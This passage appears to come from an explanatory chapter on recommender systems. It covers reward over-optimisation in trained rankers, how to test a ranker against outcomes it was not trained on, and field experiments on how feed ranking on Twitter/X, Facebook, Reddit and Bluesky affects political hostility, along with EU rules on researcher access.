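Training can produce poor results even when the objective is sound. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) studies recommenders that became less likely to include the right item after reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if the model named the item the person chose next and 0 otherwise. In theory, the policy that best balances this reward against the divergence penalty can never lower the chance that the top of the list includes the next item. The more likely the person is to choose an item, the more this policy raises its probability relative to the old policy, so any item that enters the top of the list is at least as likely to be chosen as the one it replaces. The losses came from how the training estimated this objective. It used one logged choice per person instead of true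 probabilities, updated only the items it sampled, and used one network for everybody.

A team can watch for over-optimisation by scoring the ranker's output with a second reward model that takes no part in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an influential study of language models by Gao and colleagues that measured over-optimisation this way, as the gap between the two models' scores. For a recommender, the second model would have to learn from different evidence, such as survey answers, because two models trained on clicks might both overrate clickbait. Tracking variety also helps. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* reports that when training was limited to examples where the reward model seemed reliable, engagement rose, and so did the number of product categories that people saw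 and clicked on.

### The case for engagement

Engagement often does reflect value. In the model of the two selves, a user with no impulsive pull stays longer when content is more worthwhile, so a platform can safely maximise session length if all its users are like this. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) presents another such model, alongside an experiment at Netflix. In the model, a poor recommender falls back on the most popular title, while a better one more often finds the title a viewer would like best. Engagement rises because viewers are more likely to watch a recommended title that suits them. The model assumes that viewers' choices reflect what they like, so it can't show how often viewers regret those choices. But on Kuaishou, adding questionnaire answers to the training raised both satisfaction and watch time, which suggests that the two don't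 always conflict.

Defenders of engagement also point out that paying subscribers can leave, so a service that wastes their time will lose money. This limits how badly a service can treat people, but the limit may be loose. In the table for the two selves, the user keeps coming back at p = 0.83, where a visit is worth 0.1 but could be worth 5.0. A competitor could win that user over with better content, but only if switching is easy and the user can tell in advance which service is better. Leaving a social network is harder because the user's friends are there. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that optimising retention can overlook or worsen addiction and damage to relationships.

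Data are less help in answering the objection that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones and give no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. At p = 0.8, the four extra items in a session reduce welfare from 5 to 1 because each subtracts 1 and adds nothing. If the pleasure from each item added 1.25, welfare would be 6 and the longer session would be an improvement.

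Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) raised other doubts about feeds built on people's stated values. Some thought that many users don't care or have no strong preference, and one said that what people want can change from day to day. Another suggested letting users switch between algorithms. Users would then decide for themselves which preferences to follow, whereas a feed ranked by engagement already favours their impulses whenever those produce more of the clicks.

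Such a switch could also help test whether people's deliberate preferences deserve priority. A platform could offer two feeds, one ranked by engagement and one by people's considered judgments, and delay any change between them until the next day so that a momentary impulse can't decide it. If people who have tried both mostly choose the second feed and keep it, that would be good evidence that engagement was a poor measure of what they want. If they mostly choose the first, a designer would need a strong reason to overrule them.

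## Testing a ranker against outcomes it was not trained on

When a ranker's objective drifts from what people value, its own metrics often still look good. To detect the drift, a team has to randomly assign people to different rankers and compare the groups on an outcome that was not used in training.

### The procedure

1. Choose an outcome close to the purpose of the service and keep it out of training. A news app might ask people a month later whether their time in the app was well spent.
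2. Write down which result would stop the launch.
3. Assign people at random to the old ranker or to versions that pursue the new objective to different degrees.
4. For each version, compare the change in the objective with the change in the outcome.
5. After the launch, leave some people on the old ranker and repeat the comparison.

A team has to keep the test outcome out of both the training loss and the choice between versions. Suppose it surveys the users of 20 versions and picks the one with the highest average satisfaction. If all 20 are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.18 points on a 100-point scale, the winner will look about 0.34 points better than it is, on average. The final check therefore needs new respondents or a second outcome. The outcome must also be common enough to measure. In the French job experiments, hires were too rare. Propensity-weighted estimates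 from old logs can rule out some poor versions before the test, but only for outcomes that the logs record.

To vary the degree of optimisation, the news app could blend the old and new rankers' scores in different proportions. Here are some invented results:

| Share of the new ranker's score | Minutes per day | "Time well spent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0 | 62% |
| One-third | 31.5 | 65% |
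| Two-thirds | 32.5 | 66% |
| All | 33.2 | 63% |

Testing the middle versions shows that the last step adds 0.7 minutes of viewing but lowers satisfaction by 3 percentage points, so the team should stop at two-thirds. A test of only the first and last versions would miss this drop, because viewing and satisfaction are both higher in the last version than in the first.

The stopping rule should state how much harm is acceptable, because "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small. Suppose the team will accept a fall of at most 1 point in a satisfaction score. If the estimated change is −0.5 with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to +0.5, the fall isn't statistically significant, but it could exceed the limit, so the team needs more data. If the estimate is −0.4 with an interval from −0.6 to −0.2, the fall is significant but acceptable, because the whole interval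 is within the limit. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an interval of ±0.5 points requires about 19,000 answers per group. Writing the rule in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result after months of work on a feature.

Small losses can add up across launches. If ten launches each lower satisfaction by 0.3 points, each one passes the limit, but the total loss is 3 points. Comparison with a group that keeps the old ranker throughout would reveal the total loss.

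### What short A/B tests miss

Many of the live tests described so far lasted a week or two, which is too short to show slow effects. Suppose a new ranker raises viewing by 5% among the people who stay, but raises the share who leave each month from 2% to 3%. After two weeks, total viewing is 4.5% higher than under the old ranker, so the team launches the new one and turns to other work. After about five months, total viewing drops below what it would have been under the old ranker, and after a year it is 7% lower.

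Users also affect one another. Suppose a new ranker changes people's hostility towards the other political party like this:

change in hostility = −1 × (own feed changed) − 2 × (share of friends whose feeds changed)

If a coin toss decides who gets the new ranker, about half of everyone's friends have it. Hostility falls by 2 points in the treated group and by 1 in the control group, so the test measures a fall of 1, while a full launch would lower hostility by 3. Assigning whole towns gives a closer estimate of the full launch's effect. If 80% of friendships are within a town and half the towns get the new ranker, the test measures a fall of 2.6. But there are far fewer towns than people, so the estimate is less precise. The Danish trial of job advice used a similar design, in which the share of people who got advice varied by region.

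A small test also gives creators little reason to change what they make. If a sensational headline would get 20% more views under the new ranker but only 1% of readers use that ranker, the publisher gains only 0.2% more views. Even if publishers did respond, the test and control groups would both see the more sensational headlines, so comparing the groups would not reveal the damage. A platform could launch the ranker in one country first and see how publishers there respond, although countries differ in other ways.

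### An audit of Twitter

Outsiders can also test a ranker against an outcome it was not trained on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranker had chosen for them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

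The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation (SD) of each measure among the recent tweets.

| Measure | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
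| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

People slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets the ranker chose less than the recent ones. A team that looked only at the average rating would have missed this. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so for political content, behaviour and stated preferences conflicted. Both sets of tweets reflected the accounts people had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the extra anger.

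Next, the researchers simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. However, hostility fell mainly because the feed removed tweets by the other side, including attacks on the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how users felt about either side.

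This contrasts with the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, in which people valued posts from different racial or religious groups about equally when asked. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, not only by reflex. If so, asking for more considered judgments will not necessarily produce a more balanced feed. They also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

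The simulated feed had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranker had picked about half of them for engagement. Readers might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but few may have been available. A platform could choose from many more. Each person also answered the questions about value and emotion at the same moment, so someone who disliked a tweet may have judged its author to be angrier. This is less of a worry because independent ratings of the authors' emotions by the language model GPT-4 produced similar results.

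The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study also measured reactions to individual tweets, which may not lead to a lasting change in attitudes. Testing whether they do requires an experiment that changes the feed people use.

### Scoring posts with a language model

A ranker needs to score posts for hostility itself to show people less of it without hiding opposing views. Platforms used to train a separate model for each concept on examples labelled by people, as they did for clickbait. A large language model can instead apply a definition written in ordinary language, so researchers can score posts for a new concept without first collecting thousands of labels.

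Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a ranker like this for X. When someone opened the site, a browser extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight features:

- hostility towards the other party
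- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgments of politicised facts

A post with at least four of these counted as polarising, and the server moved it up or down before the feed appeared. The whole process added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed. In earlier work, the model's ratings had matched those of trained human raters about as well as the raters matched one another. The designers set the threshold of four by judgment, and about a third of the political posts that participants saw before any reranking met it.

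Other rankers average several scores. One of the five in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design feeds that improve relations between people, uses

score = average of the positive qualities − average of the negative qualities

The positive qualities include compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the negative ones include insults and moral outrage. Suppose post A averages 0.5 on the positive qualities and 0.4 on the negative ones, while post B averages 0.3 and 0.05. A ranker that uses only the positive qualities puts A first. Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B, which puts B first.

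These scores are still proxies. Milli and colleagues point out that a language model that reads only text misses pictures and linked pages, and has its own biases. Writers may also learn which phrases the model penalises and express the same contempt in politer words, which a small experiment would not reveal.

Users could choose the values instead of the platform. In a December 2025 article for *The Conversation*, Piccardi mentioned tools such as Bonsai, a system for re-ranking feeds, as part of growing interest in letting users decide which principles shape what they see.

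### Raising and lowering hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested their ranker in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. *Science* published the results in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarisation means hostility towards supporters of the other party. The 1,256 participants used X on a computer for ten days, and the ranker did not change their feeds for the first three.

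There were two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the ranker moved polarising posts down, so the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it moved extra polarising posts up, and the treatment group saw 23% more than the control group. Afterwards, everyone rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

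| Measure | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth in surveys within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger in surveys within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

The 95% confidence intervals, shown in brackets, only just exclude zero for each result in the top row. The two results are more convincing together because they come from separate groups and point in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The average size of the two shifts is 2.3 degrees, with an interval from about 0.8 to 3.8. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift with the rise in hostility between US parties over about three years. The change in emotions did not appear in the survey after the experiment, and no survey checked whether the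 change in warmth lasted.

Warmth is a good held-out outcome because the ranker's score contained no information about it. Most participants (74%) reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, so they are less likely to have guessed the study's aim and answered accordingly.

It is less clear whether a platform would lose engagement by making the change. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

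### Five rankers on three platforms

A larger and longer test ran from September 2024 to February 2025. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five rankers, which changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. Three of the rankers came from a competition, and the researchers chose the other two. The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation that combined warmth towards each party with how comfortable people would be with friends from the other side.

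| Ranker | What it changed | Polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
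| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. In a pooled analysis planned in advance, the rankers reduced it by 0.027 SD, which was significant at the 5% level. This effect is very small. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with one of the new rankers would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person in the control group 50.8% of the time. Detecting such an effect from final scores alone would take more than 20,000 people per group. The researchers needed fewer because they pooled the rankers and compared each person's answers with their earlier ones.

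The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which some people would not consider an improvement. But general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and well-being did not change significantly. Neither did knowledge of the news, which Add News was meant to improve.

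Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The paper's subtitle refers to less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which fits the result on X better than the other two. The rise on X shows that a platform's existing ranker may not maximise even the time people spend there. Only Diverse Approval reduced time on X. A language model had selected its posts as ones that both sides would find engaging, so this result is a reason to test such predictions before trusting them.

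People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD on average. Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD) accounted for most of this. A team whose stopping rule forbids any significant fall in user experience could keep the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker but would have to reject Add News, even though Add News reduced polarisation more than any other ranker.

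Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the kinds of people who dropped out differed between groups. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because it would also reach phones, users' friends and the people who create posts. That is plausible, but an experiment that changes individual feeds can't confirm it. Creators might learn to satisfy the classifier instead of becoming more constructive.

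A smaller experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds, had more encouraging results for users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that 2,000 people were assigned to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People with the engagement-based feed also thought their network was more hostile to the other side, but they did not post, like or share differently. The third feed reduced the influence of extreme users, and after the election people enjoyed Bluesky more with it than with the engagement-based feed.

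The university's descriptions of how the third feed worked disagree. Northwestern University says it made toxic posts less likely to appear, while Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says it made no decisions about content and only reduced the visibility of the most extreme accounts. If the feed did score posts for toxicity, the fall in toxic posts shows only that it worked as designed, and users' enjoyment is the more independent check. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not hold on a more divided network.

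### Switching a whole algorithm on or off

The rankers on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge targeted particular kinds of post, but other experiments have replaced a platform's entire algorithm with a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, run in cooperation with their owner, Meta. Users given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

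A companion study, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. They saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, yet none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. Removing reshared posts did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

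Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed and of switching back. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people in each group had to switch.

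For people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and made their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Affective polarisation and support for either party did not change significantly.

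Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. The estimated change in political views was 0.02 SD, again in a conservative direction, and was not significant. This comparison included about three times as many people as the one for switching it on, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain why it found no significant effect.

X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it introduced them to, so their feed may continue to influence their views.

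However, the people in the two comparisons had chosen different feeds before the experiment. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for such characteristics did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how much control they wanted over what they read.

### Why the results differ

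| Study | Platform | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Chronological order | No detectable effect |
| *Like-minded sources* | Facebook | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on or off | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Fewer or more polarising posts | About 2 degrees in the expected direction |
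| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Five new rankers | Down by 0.027 SD |

These results conflict less than they seem to. No study found that replacing a whole algorithm with a chronological feed changes affective polarisation, and the two experiments that did change it selected posts based on their content.

A chronological feed changes several kinds of content at once, and these changes can have opposing effects. According to the summary of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the chronological feed in the Meta experiment reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. If uncivil and untrustworthy posts both make people more hostile, the two changes could cancel out. Moving polarising posts down avoids this problem because it leaves most of the feed in place.

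The amount of politics in the feed also matters. Political information and news made up a small fraction of what people saw from like-minded sources on Facebook. In the experiment on X, 32% of the posts people saw were about politics or social issues, partly because the researchers excluded anyone whose feed had less than 5%. The same change in ranking therefore affects many more political posts on X.

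The participants in the Meta studies had already used the algorithm, possibly for years. If it had changed whom they followed, as on X, a chronological feed would not undo that. Switching the algorithm off for a while had no detectable effect, but that result is weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure. A test that assigned new users to different feeds from their first day would come closer to measuring those effects.

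Finally, the positive effects are small enough that they could go undetected in another study. A null result rules out only effects larger than the study's margin of error, and 0.027 SD could fall within it. The studies also took place in different years, with different algorithms. Running the same ranker on several platforms at once, as Stray and colleagues did, removes some of these differences. A useful next step would be to test the ranker that moves polarising posts down on Facebook alone, with enough people to detect an effect half as large as the one on X.

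### What outsiders can check

Browser extensions let researchers test new rankers without a platform's permission, but recruiting and paying participants costs about $50,000 per ranker, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024). Extensions also don't work in the phone apps where most people use social media. Researchers ran larger studies with Meta's cooperation, but they could only test changes that the company had approved, as The Decoder notes.

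In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives outsiders some access to platforms' own evidence. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders and why some matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. At least once a year, they must assess whether their systems create risks, such as risks to elections, fundamental rights or mental well-being. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They have to publish reports on both, though they may remove confidential information. Regulators can also require them to explain how they designed and tested their recommenders.

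Article 40 lets researchers who meet certain conditions use data that are already public on these large platforms. Since 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The preamble to those rules mentions A/B test results as an example of such data. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

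With internal data, a researcher could check whether a platform had measured satisfaction or regret before a launch, and whether it went ahead despite a bad result. Researchers cannot check this from X's published weights, which describe what the ranker rewards but not how it affects people. But giving researchers access to data does not oblige a platform to run new experiments, so they cannot get users' answers about regret if the platform never asked.

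Researchers could run part of the missing experiment themselves by paying randomly chosen people to use the version without profiling. As on X, people who switch would still follow accounts they found through the old algorithm, so the comparison could understate that algorithm's influence.
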